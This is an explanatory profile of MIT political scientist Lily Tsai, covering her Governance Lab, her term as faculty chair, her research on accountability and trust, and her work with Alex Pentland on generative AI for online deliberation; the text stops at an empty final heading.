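# Lily L. Tsai: political scientist and founder of MIT GOV/LAB

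## Who is Lily Tsai, and what posts has she held?

Lily L. Tsai is a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she holds the Ford professorship and chaired the faculty from 2021 to 2023. She founded and directs the MIT Governance Lab (MIT GOV/LAB), a research group that tests ways to engage citizens and make governments responsive. She became known for a 2007 book on why some Chinese villages get good public services without democratic elections. Her second book, published in 2021, is about punishment and the popularity of authoritarian leaders.

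People interested in AI and democracy read her later work. Since 2024 she has written, often with the MIT computer scientist Alex Pentland, about how generative AI can help deliberation. Deliberation is structured discussion in which people give reasons, hear other views and may revise their own before a decision. She also helped build deliberation.io, an open-source platform for holding such discussions online. She already had some practical experience with deliberation. Her lab had spent a decade working with governments and civic groups, and as faculty chair she had led about a thousand professors through months of debate over a page and a half of text.

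Tsai studied English literature, creative writing and international relations at Stanford, then earned an MA in political science at Berkeley and a PhD in government at Harvard, according to MIT Concourse's *Lily Tsai*. She joined the MIT faculty in 2004. Her first book won the Society for Comparative Research's 2007–08 Dogan Award. In 2015 she received the Levitan Prize, the highest research prize of MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences (SHASS), according to MIT Office of Graduate Education's *Lily Tsai*. She has also won MIT awards for undergraduate teaching and for mentoring graduate students.

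### The Governance Lab

When O'Neill (2015) interviewed Tsai for the MIT magazine *Spectrum* and asked why she had started the lab, Tsai described visiting the Chinese village where her mother had spent her first years. Her grandfather's mud-brick house was basically unchanged after six decades, and the village still had no running water or electricity. Tsai concluded that hard work by individuals does not produce public goods, which are services a whole community can use, such as roads, schools and running water. "Fundamentally, poverty and development are political problems," she said. In her view, large sums of aid often make no visible difference because a lack of money is not the problem. She wanted to increase accountability, which means that officials must answer to citizens for what they do and face consequences if they fail them.

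Tsai called better development "impossible" without more citizen voice and accountability. One village cannot support a claim that strong, so it is better read as the hypothesis the lab set out to work on.

The lab calls its method engaged scholarship. MIT GOV/LAB's *Engaged Scholarship Tools* (2021), a workbook for researchers and their partners, defines this as "rigorous research that is co-created by practitioners and grounded in local problems." The partners are civil society organizations, funders and governments. As MIT ILP describes the process, researchers start with open-ended fieldwork and use it to form hypotheses about how a program or technology might produce the result the partner wants. They then run focused studies and experiments to find out which design choices work in that place. The early studies were fairly small and short, so that a partner could adjust its program while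 it was still running.

In its first years, for example, the lab worked with a nongovernmental organization in Liberia that was trying several kinds of outreach to officials. The lab's task was to find out what made citizens and government more likely to cooperate. The lab has also partnered with governments. In 2020, it worked with Sierra Leone's government and the Institute for Governance Reform on a rapid survey to inform the country's Covid-19 policy.

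The lab works this way because it thinks practitioners who help design a study are more likely to use its results. That is plausible, but the lab doesn't claim to have measured it. The approach also carries a risk, because a partner that helps choose the question has a stake in the answer, and a larger one if it is also paying. Outside money is important to this work. MIT's annual report *Department of Political Science* lists about $1.1 million in new grants to Tsai in 2016–17, including $600,000 from the Ford Foundation and $150,000 from Twaweza East Africa, a civil society organization, on top of $1.4 million in continuing grants. The lab does publish null results, meaning failures to find the effect a study was designed to detect, and this is one check on the risk. Several appear in the list of her work in MIT GOV/LAB's *Lily L. Tsai*.

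MIT's pages give different dates for the lab's founding. The lab and Darmofal (2026), in *Introducing the new Concourse faculty director*, give 2014, while MIT Concourse and MIT Political Science's *Lily L. Tsai* give 2016. O'Neill's account, the earliest, gives August 2013. None of these is a founding document, so it is unclear whether the lab began in 2013 or 2014. But its work began before 2016, because according to O'Neill, the lab already had five PhD students, two project managers and projects under way in eight countries, from Bangladesh to Uruguay, in spring 2015. The 2016 date might mark a formal change in the lab's standing or funding, but this is a guess.

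Tsai still runs MIT GOV/LAB. The lab's entries from June and August 2026 list her as director and Nuole (Lula) Chen as research director. The department's current profile lists her only as the lab's founder, and as director of the Concourse Program.

### Chair of the faculty

The chair is the MIT faculty's highest representative and serves for two years, after a year as chair-elect. MIT's *The Chair of the Faculty* (2025), a job description written for nominees, describes the duties. The chair meets the president every two weeks and heads the Faculty Policy Committee, which interprets academic policy and manages the faculty's other committees. The chair also attends the quarterly meetings of the Corporation, MIT's governing board, and hosts monthly meals for randomly chosen professors. The president and other senior officers then receive notes from these meals that omit the speakers' names.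 When a problem fits no standing committee, the chair can set up a temporary one. Most of the post's influence therefore lies in bringing people together and deciding what they discuss. Some details have changed since Tsai's term. Since September 2024, the president has opened and closed faculty meetings, and the chair has presided over the main business.

Tsai took over from the chemist Rick Danheiser on July 1, 2021, as the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2021) announced. The agenda for her first meeting, on September 22, covered Covid-19 on campus and the sale of the online course provider edX, according to The Tech's *New officer team, COVID-19 operations, and edX transaction presented* (2021). Within weeks, MIT canceled that year's Carlson Lecture, a talk on planetary atmospheres by the University of Chicago geophysicist Dorian Abbot, who had argued publicly that merit should come before identity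 in college admissions. The cancellation drew heavy criticism from outside MIT and divided the faculty.

MIT held two faculty forums on the affair, on October 27 and November 3, and Tsai polled those present. The MIT Free Speech Alliance, an advocacy group that campaigned against the cancellation, reports the results on its page *Faculty Polls*. At the first forum, 52% said they felt on an everyday basis that their own voices or their colleagues' were constrained at MIT, as did 60% at the second. The shares who said they worried that those voices were increasingly in jeopardy "given the current atmosphere in society" were 77% and 79%.

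These figures do not prove a crisis of self-censorship, although the Alliance took them as proof. The first question combined a person's own voice with those of colleagues, and the wording of the second included part of the answer. About 100 to 120 people attended one forum and 50 to 60 attended the other, so even if everyone present voted, fewer than a hundred people reported constraint. MIT had 1,053 faculty members in 2020–21, according to MIT's *Chair of the Faculty*. The polls did show that a sizable group of professors was unhappy enough to attend and say so.

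L. Rafael Reif, then MIT's president, asked the provost, the chancellor and Tsai to assemble a working group. It began in early 2022 under professors Penny Chisholm and Phil Clay. MIT's *Report of the MIT Ad Hoc Working Group on Free Expression* (2022), dated June 24, says the group was asked to review MIT's existing statements on free expression, recommend changes, gather community comments, and devise scenarios showing how the recommendations applied. The group also drafted a statement of principle and recommended that the faculty consider it.

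Tsai's main part began on September 1, when she, the new provost Cynthia Barnhart and the chancellor Melissa Nobles sent the draft to the whole faculty, in a letter published with Reif's *Letter regarding proposed free expression statement from MIT*. They invited professors to two online forums, on September 8 and 22, and asked those who could not come to write in. Faculty were to spend most of each forum talking in small, randomly assigned breakout groups, the same format as the previous autumn's forums. Random assignment helps mix opinions, since people who choose their own groups tend to join those who already agree with them.

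Amending the text was slower. The MIT Faculty Newsletter (2022) complained that at least half a dozen faculty meetings that semester would go to the "unwieldy business" of having large numbers of professors edit it. The same article took the long negotiations as a sign that people were eager for more meaningful engagement in faculty governance, but wondered whether it took a highly visible controversy to get them involved.

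The faculty adopted the statement on December 21, 2022. The College Fix reported the vote as 98 to 52 in *MIT faculty adopt free expression statement that protects ‘offensive’ speech*, citing an unnamed "source close to MIT". The published statement gives the adoption date but no tally. If the figure is right, the statement passed by nearly two to one, but only about one in seven faculty members voted. The MIT Free Speech Alliance described the 52 as a core opposition to free expression and attributed the low turnout to fear of retaliation from them. The vote count alone doesn't support either claim. Someone could have voted no because of a particular clause or the way the meetings had gone.

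The central commitments seem to have stayed the same through months of editing. The Tech's *Proposal for revised statement on freedom of expression and academic expression released* (2022) quoted three passages from the September draft that appear word for word in the final text. One excludes threats, harassment and other speech that the First Amendment does not cover, another allows limits on the time, place and manner of protests, and the third commits MIT to hosting speakers whose views many on campus reject. MIT's *Statement on Freedom of Expression and Academic Freedom* (2022) also contains the sentence that drew most notice, "We cannot prohibit speech that some experience as offensive or injurious." It adds a responsibility to consider possible offense and the risk of discouraging others from speaking. It allows protesters to criticize a speaker but not to stop the speech.

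Sally Kornbluth became president in January 2023 and endorsed the statement the following month, after a faculty meeting had completed the review, as the MIT Free Speech Alliance (2023) reported. She then asked the chancellor, the provost and the faculty chair to lead the follow-up. The working group and the professors who amended the statement deserve credit for its wording. Tsai was responsible for the process, which produced a decision most voters accepted. Nobody could determine whether the forums changed anyone's mind without asking the same people before and after.

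During her term, MIT was also working out how to handle research ties with China. In 2023 she and seven co-authors published an article in *Science*, "Managing US-China university research, risks, and relations." Her co-authors included China scholars, such as M. Taylor Fravel, who works on Chinese military strategy, and scientists and engineers, such as the roboticist Daniela Rus. Tsai had studied Chinese local government since before her first book, so the subject was related to both her research and her role as chair. That spring, the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2023) ran a piece on MIT's approach to engagement with China. The same issue introduced her successor as chair, Mary C. Fuller.

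### Compass, Concourse and the Social Intelligence Mission

The Compass Initiative, which Tsai co-leads, grew out of what she had heard from students and faculty as chair. After stepping down in 2023, she invited colleagues from every SHASS department to discuss what every MIT student should know by graduation, according to MIT TLL's *Compass*. One answer was that students should be able to debate to understand each other rather than to win. The initiative brings together faculty and students from the humanities and the sciences to design classes and activities on moral and civic questions.

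Its main product is an undergraduate class, first taught as a pilot in spring 2025. More than 30 faculty from 19 departments helped design it. Students watch recorded lectures at home and spend class time in discussion. MIT News' *What do we owe each other?* describes a session in which they re-enacted a 1976 Cambridge City Council hearing on whether to allow recombinant DNA research, the splicing of genes from different organisms, in local laboratories. Each student argued as an assigned historical figure, and one had to speak for James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, whose views contradicted the student's own. In another session, students took a position on whether meritocracy makes a society just and could change it during the debate. This was deliberation in the sense defined above, and the instructors watched for revised opinions.

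Outsiders can't easily judge how well the class works. MIT News relied on two enthusiastic students and Tsai, who spoke of "magical alchemy." The organizers' surveys from before and after the semester would be better evidence, but MIT TLL mentions them without giving results.

In her newest teaching post, Tsai directs Concourse, a first-year program that links science with the humanities. She succeeded Anne McCants on August 1, 2026. Darmofal, the vice chancellor who announced the appointment, cited her work on teaching and advising and how easily she connects people from different disciplines. He also mentioned a course called Democracy and AI and an AI for Democracy reading group, which her lab developed with the computing college's program on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing.

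In 2026 she also took on a research role as co-leader of the new Social Intelligence Mission. The mission is part of the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence, a community of scientists, engineers and others who want to understand how brains produce intelligence and how to replicate it in artificial systems. The mission's name suggests that it will study intelligence among people in groups, which would fit Tsai's work on trust and cooperation, but the Quest's *Lily Tsai* gives only the name and launch year and does not describe a program of work.

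## What did her research on accountability and trust find?

In her first book, Tsai asks why officials would serve the public when nobody can vote them out, and answers that they may want their neighbors' respect. Her later studies examine what makes people trust or support a government, in contexts including anticorruption campaigns, an epidemic, policing and online services. Several of them found no effect from the program they tested.

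### Poor villages with unequal services

In the winter of 2001, Tsai took a fourteen-hour bus ride from the coastal city of Xiamen into the mountains of Jiangxi province to reach two neighboring villages, High Mountain and Li Settlement. Both villages were poor, Tsai (2007) recounts in *Governance and Informal Institutions of Accountability*, the opening chapter of her first book. Income per person was half the national average, even with the money that migrant workers sent home, and most houses had walls of pounded clay and windows without glass. Yet Li Settlement's officials had paved the main road. They used their contacts among higher officials to get a bank loan of 90,000 yuan (about $11,000), and they worked from home to avoid spending public money on an office.

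*Accountability without Democracy* (2007) examines why Chinese villages, even neighboring ones, often spent very differently on public services. When Tsai did her research, between 1999 and 2002, the state expected village governments to organize their own roads and schools and to pay for them mainly from village resources. How well a village did therefore depended heavily on its officials.

Political scientists usually treat public goods as a problem of collective action. Everyone can use a road whether or not they helped pay for it, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Tsai pointed out that when a government builds the road, officials may also keep the money, even if every villager pays. In a chapter for a World Bank volume, Odugbemi and Lee's *Accountability through Public Opinion* (2011), she explained how villagers can prevent this.

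Her explanation starts with moral standing, the esteem people give to someone who does more good than most. Officials have reason to want it because being respected is pleasant and can help them get ahead in business and society. Villagers are also more willing to go along with state policies when they respect the person enforcing them. But villagers can only reward good conduct if they and their officials agree on what it is, and if everyone can see who lives up to it.

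A solidary group makes both more likely. Its members share moral obligations as well as interests, as in a temple community or a lineage (a group of families descended from a common ancestor). Such groups have standards for what members owe and hold gatherings where everyone learns who has contributed.

Tsai expected a solidary group to improve public services only if it was both encompassing and embedding. An encompassing group is open to everyone under the local government. Otherwise, officials can earn respect by favoring the group's members over other villagers. An embedding group includes the officials themselves. Officials outside the group have no standing in it to gain, however well they govern. A citizens' watchdog organization in an American town is encompassing but keeps officials at a distance. Tsai thinks that can work well in a democracy, where dissatisfied citizens can remove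 an official at the next election, but their disapproval has much less effect where they lack that power.

### A temple, a church and a divided village

West Gate, a village of about 3,900 people in Fujian province, shows how the mechanism is supposed to work. A council runs the village temple and organizes festivals for the whole community. Residents are expected to donate, and the council posts each donor's name and amount on the temple wall. The Communist Party discourages "superstitious" activities, so officials do not lead the temple, but they take part as ordinary members. The village Party secretary gave 2,000 yuan to a rebuilding project, about as much as the average rural Chinese person earned in a year.

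The council helps the officials in return by getting villagers to attend government meetings, and it persuaded some villagers to let a public drainage channel cross their land. The head of the council said the temple gives officials "half of the spotlight." Tsai found these officials very responsive to villagers' demands for services.

In South Bend, in the northern province of Hebei, almost everyone was Christian, and about a third of the village attended any given service. The church collected about 3,000 yuan a year in donations, more than the village government raised in taxes. But the Party bars its members from church activities, so the Party secretary could not earn standing there. He complained to Tsai that villagers didn't trust him because he never went to church. His government spent its money on officials' wages and organized no public services, and many villagers evaded their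 taxes.

Pan Settlement, also in Hebei, has three lineages, each covering part of the village. Two of them have been rivals for decades and accuse each other of corruption and favoritism. Officials belong to these lineages, but the respect they earn in one lineage gives them little standing in another. The officials have been unable to organize projects as large as those in neighboring villages.

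The contrast between West Gate and South Bend fits the theory, but it has another possible explanation. The ban that keeps officials out of church also puts them on the side of a state that is suspicious of the villagers' religion, and villagers might resent them for that alone. In *Lineages and Local Governance*, the book's sixth chapter, Tsai argues that comparing lineages with each other avoids this problem. Lineages have similar rules and rituals everywhere, and almost all include village officials, but some cover a whole village and others only part of it. Li Settlement has a lineage that covers everyone, and its officials got the road paved. But Li Settlement is in the south and Pan Settlement is in the north, so comparing these two villages isn't conclusive.

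### The survey of 316 villages

Tsai spent ten months on case studies in seven provinces. She also surveyed 316 villages, chosen at random within eight counties in Shanxi, Hebei, Jiangxi and Fujian. These four provinces differ in wealth and cover both north and south. Her six measures of public services were government spending per person on public projects, paved roads, paved paths, classrooms usable in the rain, how new the school building was, and running water. She published the results in the book and in *Solidary Groups, Informal Accountability, and Local Public Goods Provision in Rural China* (2007), an article in the *American Political Science Review*.

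Villages with temples had better public services. An average village with a temple manager invested 99 yuan per person (about $12), compared with 61 yuan in one without. The chance of having a paved road was 59% with a temple manager and 49% without. The differences were larger for villagewide lineages, which Tsai identified by a single working ancestral hall, the building where a lineage honors its ancestors. Villages with one such hall invested 132 yuan per person, twice as much as villages with no hall, and had a 75% chance of a paved road. Churches and lineages that covered only part of a village were not associated with better services.

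Neither money nor elections seemed to improve public services much. Tsai found no significant positive effect of income per person, government assets or tax revenue. More industrial villages had somewhat better roads and water, but their governments didn't invest more, so private money may have paid for these. The estimated effects of elections were very small and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Tsai suggested that villagers often learned about corruption too late, when they could vote an official out but not necessarily get the money back.

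This does not mean that elections are useless, since village elections were new and the institutions that make elections work elsewhere were weak. The survey also compared how much elections and solidary groups mattered separately, which leaves open whether elections work better in villages that already have strong groups.

### Do the groups really hold officials to account?

The main statistical objection is that the survey observed each village only once, so cause and effect could be reversed. Xu and Yao (2014), in *Informal Institutions, Collective Action, and Public Investment in Rural China*, point out that community groups may flourish because a place already has good infrastructure or rising living standards. Some other lasting feature of a village could also produce both the groups and these conditions.

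Tsai did not find that churches and smaller lineages were more common in well-served villages, as they should have been if good services simply encouraged people to form groups. Income did not predict services either, which makes it less likely that wealth explains both the groups and the services. But neither result excludes an unmeasured cause of both, such as a long local habit of cooperation.

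Xu and Yao tried to deal with the problem by following 220 villages from 1986 to 2005 and comparing each village with itself under different leaders. When the elected village chair came from one of the two largest clans, public investment was more than 35% higher on average. The link was stronger where the clan had maintained a lineage hall since before elections began. This is better evidence than Tsai's that lineages affect public spending, because a village's lasting features cannot explain changes within that village.

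However, the study challenges her explanation. Villagers paid more in levies when a chair from a large clan was in office, which suggests that clans helped leaders raise money. Xu and Yao reasoned that if clans had also held these leaders to account, the leaders should have spent less on administration, which covers officials' own consumption and can hide embezzlement. The leaders did not spend less. Xu and Yao concluded that clans mainly solved the collective action problem, and that there was little evidence of accountability.

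That test is indirect. An official who wants to be respected might build a road and still enjoy the banquets, and villagers may pay levies more willingly because they expect a clansman to answer to them. Xu and Yao accept that they cannot entirely rule out accountability. But their results also fit poorly with Tsai's requirement that a group cover the whole village. A large clan in their data might include only 30% of the population, and its leaders still raised investment. Xu and Yao suggest that elections gave these smaller groups a new political role.

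A more troubling objection comes from Mattingly (2016), who accepts in *Elite Capture* that lineages improve public services but finds that they also help officials take villagers' land. In a national survey, having a lineage leader become a village official was associated with a 14 to 20 percent increase in the likelihood of a land seizure. In a separate survey experiment, villagers were more willing to comply with a seizure when lineage leaders endorsed it.

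Mattingly's explanation is that land seizures involve much more money. An average village spends about $15,000 a year on public goods, while local governments can gain at least ten times that from a single acre of seized land. A leader who would not risk his reputation over a road budget may risk it over land. In one Guangdong village, the village chief, who was also the informal head of the lineage, and the Party secretary won over the heads of the other important families, then gave about 30 plots of farmland to an outside entrepreneur, probably illegally. Petitions tended to surge after lineage leaders took land, which suggests that villagers felt cheated.

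Tsai's theory and Mattingly's findings can both be right. West Gate's officials belonged to the temple group but did not run it, so the people who conferred respect did not hold office. Mattingly studied cases in which the same person led the group and held office. Tsai's model requires officials to belong to the group, and it should probably also require that they not lead it.

In her 2011 chapter, written before either of these studies, Tsai acknowledged other limits. She thought the system might work only in villages and towns, since a city or a country is unlikely to have one group that includes everyone. She also warned that it could relieve pressure on the state and so delay reforms that would serve citizens better in the long run. Her evidence comes from rural China, although she drew lessons for developing countries in general. The best supported and most modest of these lessons is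 that different kinds of social groups affect government differently.

### Why punishment wins support

Tsai's second book, *When People Want Punishment* (2021), extends the idea of moral standing from village officials to national rulers. It argues that people expect their government to provide retributive justice, punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it, whether or not this prevents later wrongs. When a ruler punishes corrupt subordinates, citizens see that the ruler shares their idea of right and wrong. They may then support the ruler, obey more willingly and participate more in public life, even though they have few political rights.

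This would help explain why some authoritarian governments are popular without relying only on fear, propaganda or economic growth. Tsai also applies the argument to elected leaders who are becoming more authoritarian. In MIT's *Punishment for the people*, she said successful authoritarians know how much their citizens need "a stable social and moral order, arguably before anything else."

A simpler explanation for the popularity of anticorruption campaigns is that people may see a government able to catch and punish its own officials as competent. A real crackdown shows both competence and moral commitment, so its popularity can't show which one people are responding to. To separate the two, Tsai, Minh Trinh and Shiyao Liu used survey experiments in China, randomly varying what respondents read and comparing their answers.

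According to MIT GOV/LAB, *What Makes Anticorruption Punishment Popular?* argues that punishing corruption is popular both because carrying a case through to the end signals that the government is capable and because the punishment itself signals that it is moral. Leaders benefited even when their anticorruption campaigns had no tangible results.

These experiments support the book's central claim better than its broader claims. They suggest that people value punishment for more than the competence it demonstrates. They do not show that moral order comes "before anything else," which would require comparing it with safety, income and much else. Evidence from China can't establish why voters in a weakening democracy turn to a strongman. Survey answers may not predict whether people would obey the government or defend it in a crisis.

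Two of Tsai's other studies of China give reason not to assume that quiet citizens are satisfied. In a 2015 article she described "constructive noncompliance," in which people break a rule and justify doing so as useful criticism of a policy. In 2017 she and Yiqing Xu, her co-author on the study of clans, reported that people with political connections were more likely than others to complain to the authorities about public services, even though they were no more dissatisfied. A government that relies on complaints will therefore hear too much from people with connections.

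### Trust during the Ebola epidemic

Tsai, Robert Blair and Benjamin Morse studied trust in government during Liberia's Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, when many people distrusted the government and its control measures were unpopular. They analyzed a large representative survey of the capital, Monrovia. People who distrusted the government took fewer precautions against Ebola and complied less with its control policies, according to MIT GOV/LAB. The team also surveyed residents late in the epidemic and twice afterwards to track their use of other health services.

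The survey shows that distrust and noncompliance were correlated, but it cannot show that distrust caused the noncompliance. People who suffered most in the epidemic might have both lost faith in the government and been less able to follow its rules.

In a second study, published in 2020, Tsai, Morse and Blair examined what a distrusted government can do about this. Liberia's government had sent canvassers door to door to persuade residents to comply voluntarily, and the researchers found that the campaign increased both compliance and trust. They attributed its success to the canvassers' place in the community. Residents could monitor them and hold them responsible for what they said, which made the message more believable. This is close to the argument of Tsai's first book, since in both cases an agent of the state behaves better, or seems more credible, because he has to live among the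 people he serves. However, the government did not set up the campaign as an experiment, so the estimated effect depends on how well the researchers accounted for differences between the people it reached and those it missed.

### What the null results rule out

A null result can count heavily against a popular idea, especially one that governments and donors are already paying for. But it does not prove that a program has no effect, because a study that is too small or imprecise can miss a small effect.

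One such idea is that citizens will demand better services once they know how bad the services are. Tsai, Evan Lieberman and Daniel Posner tested it in a 2014 study of a large education program in two rural districts of Kenya. The program gave people information and encouraged them to act to improve children's learning. They found no evidence that it changed what people did, either privately or together with others. This casts doubt on the claim that information is enough by itself, but leaves open whether it helps when people also know what to do with it and expect officials to respond. The three researchers went on to identify conditions that have to be in place before information can lead people to act.

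The broadest null result concerns community policing, in which officers try to build closer relations with residents. A 2021 article in *Science*, which Tsai co-wrote with many others, studied programs in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. The programs neither made citizens trust the police more nor cut crime. Bad luck or an unusual police force could explain a failure in one country, but is less likely to explain failures in six. The study is therefore evidence against adopting community policing as a general remedy in such countries. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a police force had the money and the will to do it thoroughly, because the programs ran into practical difficulties. Door-to-door contact did work in Liberia during the epidemic, perhaps because residents could hold a canvasser from their own community to account in a way they could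 not with a police officer.

Tsai's most recent null result, from June 2026, comes from an experiment on whether partnering with a trusted company increases trust in a government. She and her colleagues told Kenyans about a new online portal for government services, randomly describing it as the work of a trusted company, the government, or the two in partnership. MIT GOV/LAB reports no evidence of "trust transfer" from the company to the government. Because the descriptions were randomly assigned, differences between the groups' earlier opinions are unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The result suggests that a government should not expect a respected partner's name to improve its own reputation. But the experiment tested only what people thought after learning about the portal, so a service that works well for years might still earn trust.

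## How did she come to work on AI, and what does she argue?

Tsai's lab spent years studying whether technology could bring citizens and officials closer together before she wrote about AI. She now argues that generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request) can help large numbers of people deliberate if designers start from democratic principles and test what they build. Critics question whether governments would listen to the results and whether AI should have any part in democratic decisions.

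### From town halls to WhatsApp

Around 2015, MIT GOV/LAB worked with MindMixer, a company with an online platform for commenting on local government decisions, to compare online feedback with what people said at town hall meetings. The researchers wanted to know whether the platform attracted people who would never have gone to a meeting, whether their comments differed, and whether officials valued one channel more than the other. The last question is the most relevant to Tsai's later work, because even many new comments achieve little if officials ignore them.

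In Kenya, the lab ran experiments with two civic technology groups, mySociety and Mzalendo, to see whether theories of participation also held online. Mzalendo's website tracks bills and the performance of members of parliament. According to MIT GOV/LAB's *Online Civic Engagement in Kenya*, the site mostly serves Kenyans with relatively high incomes and education. The experiments therefore looked at people who already had the means to take part in politics, and could reveal little about those whom poverty keeps out.

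The lab later ran its usual short experiments with civic technology organizations in the US, Guatemala, Kenya, Uruguay and Liberia. Luminate's *Increasing the Impact of Civic Tech Platforms* reports early results suggesting that these organizations were good at making platforms easy to use. In South Africa, the civic technology organization Grassroot had built a messaging platform that supported more meetings and petitions, but community engagement dropped off steeply, according to Grassroot and MIT GOV/LAB's *A Novel Approach to Civic Pedagogy* (2020). The two groups then piloted a WhatsApp course for community organizers, which seemed to help them learn from each other but needed further trials.

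This report infers from the order of her work, not from her own account, that these projects led to her writing on generative AI. But the earlier research clearly influenced the later work. Pentland and Tsai cite her study of Liberia's Ebola canvassers as evidence that costly signals of good intentions build trust, and they cite her work on punishment when describing how authoritarians benefit from fear of opponents.

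### Principles for AI in public debate

On March 26, 2024, Tsai, Pentland and colleagues published the first of the AI papers, *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*. It offers a framework for judging when generative AI helps online deliberation and when it does harm. Tsai and her colleagues consider using AI to keep discussion civil, help participants understand each other, give feedback that brings views closer together, and turn citizens' opinions into something governments can use.

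They wanted an alternative to social media, where, in a remark they paraphrase from Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, talking politics is like doing so in a nightclub. The framework in *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms* begins with the least that democratic traditions require of a platform. It should preserve people's agency and autonomy, encourage mutual respect, promote fairness, equality and inclusion, and make people more capable citizens. Later that year, Pentland and Tsai (2024), in *Toward building deliberative digital media*, restated the framework as four principles:

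- Generative AI should assist citizens without reducing their agency.
- It should treat citizens as political equals and help them to respect each other.
- It should protect them from biased algorithms and malicious users, and also foster the trust that deliberation needs.
- It should not carry out citizens' responsibilities for them or represent them in making policy.

Tsai described the risks in a talk on April 30, 2024, which was published with a talk by Pentland as *Creating New Models for a Better World with AI* (Pentland and Tsai, 2024). A chatbot might push people towards agreement just because it writes in a friendlier or more authoritative voice than they do. It might also produce agreement so quickly that nobody has time to think of a better solution, or make participants so dependent on it that they stop engaging with other views. She also warned that AI moderators could censor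 too much, or censor some viewpoints more than others, and that outsiders could manipulate a discussion.

These risks make the principles hard to apply together. A moderator strict enough to protect people from abuse will sometimes remove an angry comment that deserved a hearing. If angry comments come mostly from people with a grievance, removing them also fails to treat citizens as equals. The principles alone don't determine how to weigh these mistaken removals against the abuse a more lenient moderator would let through, so somebody has to decide.

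### How to redesign a platform

In the October article, Pentland and Tsai propose changes to digital media that mostly do not need AI. They start with misinformation, which spreads quickly because platforms reward impulsive sharing. They argue that a platform meant for deliberation should drop the instant repost button and ask people to pause and reflect before they share. Several studies have found that such prompts substantially reduce the spread of misinformation. The prompts also tend to reduce the profits of companies that depend on keeping users engaged, so Pentland and Tsai suspect that most current platforms are unsuitable for discussing controversial topics.

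They then turn to fear of political opponents. Pentland and his co-authors had studied what they called the "subversion dilemma," after the security dilemma in international relations, in which two countries that both want peace arm against each other until one attacks. Similarly, voters who believe their opponents are about to break democratic rules may let their own party break them first. Alia Braley, Pentland and two colleagues found that Americans who learned more about their opponents' actual intentions trusted them more and voted more often for candidates who supported democracy.

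A much larger study, with 32,059 participants and 25 interventions, also found that correcting such misperceptions reduced support for undemocratic practices. Pentland and Tsai expect similar effects on real platforms because the study took place in a typical online environment. That is optimistic, because people on a platform, unlike study participants, haven't agreed to answer questions and can ignore a quiz about the other party.

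Pentland and Tsai's most contentious proposal is to tax accounts in proportion to their followers, perhaps with the first 10,000 exempt. Accounts with many followers attract still more, and earlier mathematical work by Pentland and others had concluded that a few accounts would inevitably dominate a platform with this feedback unless something weakened it. Pentland and Tsai answer the objection that a tax would restrict free speech by arguing that influencers are businesses, and that businesses have always paid to use public resources, as magazines pay for postage. This answer works for an account that sells advertising, but it is less convincing for an unpaid campaigner with 50,000 followers, who would have to pay more as more people chose to listen.

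Pentland and Tsai also want to reward participation, since poorer people and minorities have little reason to spend time on discussions in which they have little influence. They point to a study in which a cash lottery raised voter turnout, apparently most among people of lower socioeconomic status, though they say the idea needs more research. They also suggest giving people more lottery tickets if the policy they pick turns out to be popular, which would create a kind of prediction market. But this would pay people to guess what others will support, so someone who preferred an unpopular policy would do better to back the likely winner. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Tsai's insistence in her April talk on protecting minority views.

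### What they like about Polis

Pentland and Tsai analyze Polis, a platform that governments on three continents have used to consult citizens. As they describe it, people post short anonymous comments on a policy question and vote other people's comments up or down. They cannot reply to comments, which makes it hard to start a fight. Statistical software groups people who vote alike and draws a map of the groups, so everyone can see where opinions divide and overlap. This gives participants who want more votes a reason to write comments that appeal to more than one group.

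Two rules seem especially important to Pentland and Tsai. Each participant is a verified person who can post only a few comments a day, so influencers and political campaigns cannot take over. People must also vote on others' comments before adding their own, so they learn what others think first. According to Tang, people who see "the face of the crowd" and have no reply button stop wasting time on divisive statements.

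This is a plausible account of why Polis might work, but it is weak evidence that Polis does work. The claim that Polis brings citizens to consensus within two or three weeks comes from press coverage. Polis also differs from social media in several ways, so it is impossible to tell from its successes which feature mattered. Pentland and Tsai rely partly on experiments about financial decisions to support the value of showing people the range of opinion. A financial forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, and learning from the crowd can make it more accurate. Many political disagreements have no outcome that proves one side right, so people who move towards the crowd on them may only be conforming.

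### Should AI help people agree?

Pentland and Tsai see three main uses for generative AI on a platform like Polis. The most modest is to remind people to be civil as they write. They cite work by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who found that an AI system could do this without influencing users' opinions. Another is to draw better maps of opinion, including maps that show which way a discussion is heading.

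The third use is to help people find statements they agree on. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained a language model to write statements that a group with diverse opinions would probably accept, and participants preferred these to human-written statements more than 65% of the time. Pentland and Tsai suggest that the AI could instead estimate how many more people would agree with a participant who changed a comment in one or two places, because simply showing people the AI's statements might, they say, amount to "leading the witness."

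This leaves the decision with the participant, so it respects the first principle better than a finished consensus statement does. It may still make people's comments blander. A participant who sees that deleting her most unusual point would win 200 more votes has a strong reason to delete it, and that point might have been the new idea the discussion needed. Pentland and Tsai call for experiments on helping people write more effective comments. These experiments should measure which ideas people drop as well as how much agreement rises.

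A more basic objection is that some political work should not be given to machines, even if they do it well. Lazar and Manuali (2024) examine proposals to have large language models (LLMs) summarize what citizens say, aggregate their opinions and predict how they would vote. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, they argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, apart from the decisions they produce, and that automating these parts destroys some of their value. People who disagree deeply also need fair and transparent procedures for settling their differences. Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep LLMs well away from formal democratic decisions. They are more open to using them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

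Tsai agrees with part of this. Her fourth principle rules out an AI that votes or speaks for citizens, which is the most troubling of the uses Lazar and Manuali discuss. She disagrees with them about AI that summarizes opinions or suggests compromises when a government is consulting the public. Pentland and Tsai's article came out in the same month and does not discuss their argument. The best reply it contains is that a well-designed tool leaves each person to decide what to say. That seems adequate when a consultation is only advisory and people can read the original comments. It seems less adequate when the result binds everyone, because a slanted summary could then change the law, and few people would have time to check it against thousands of comments.

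### A public square with edges

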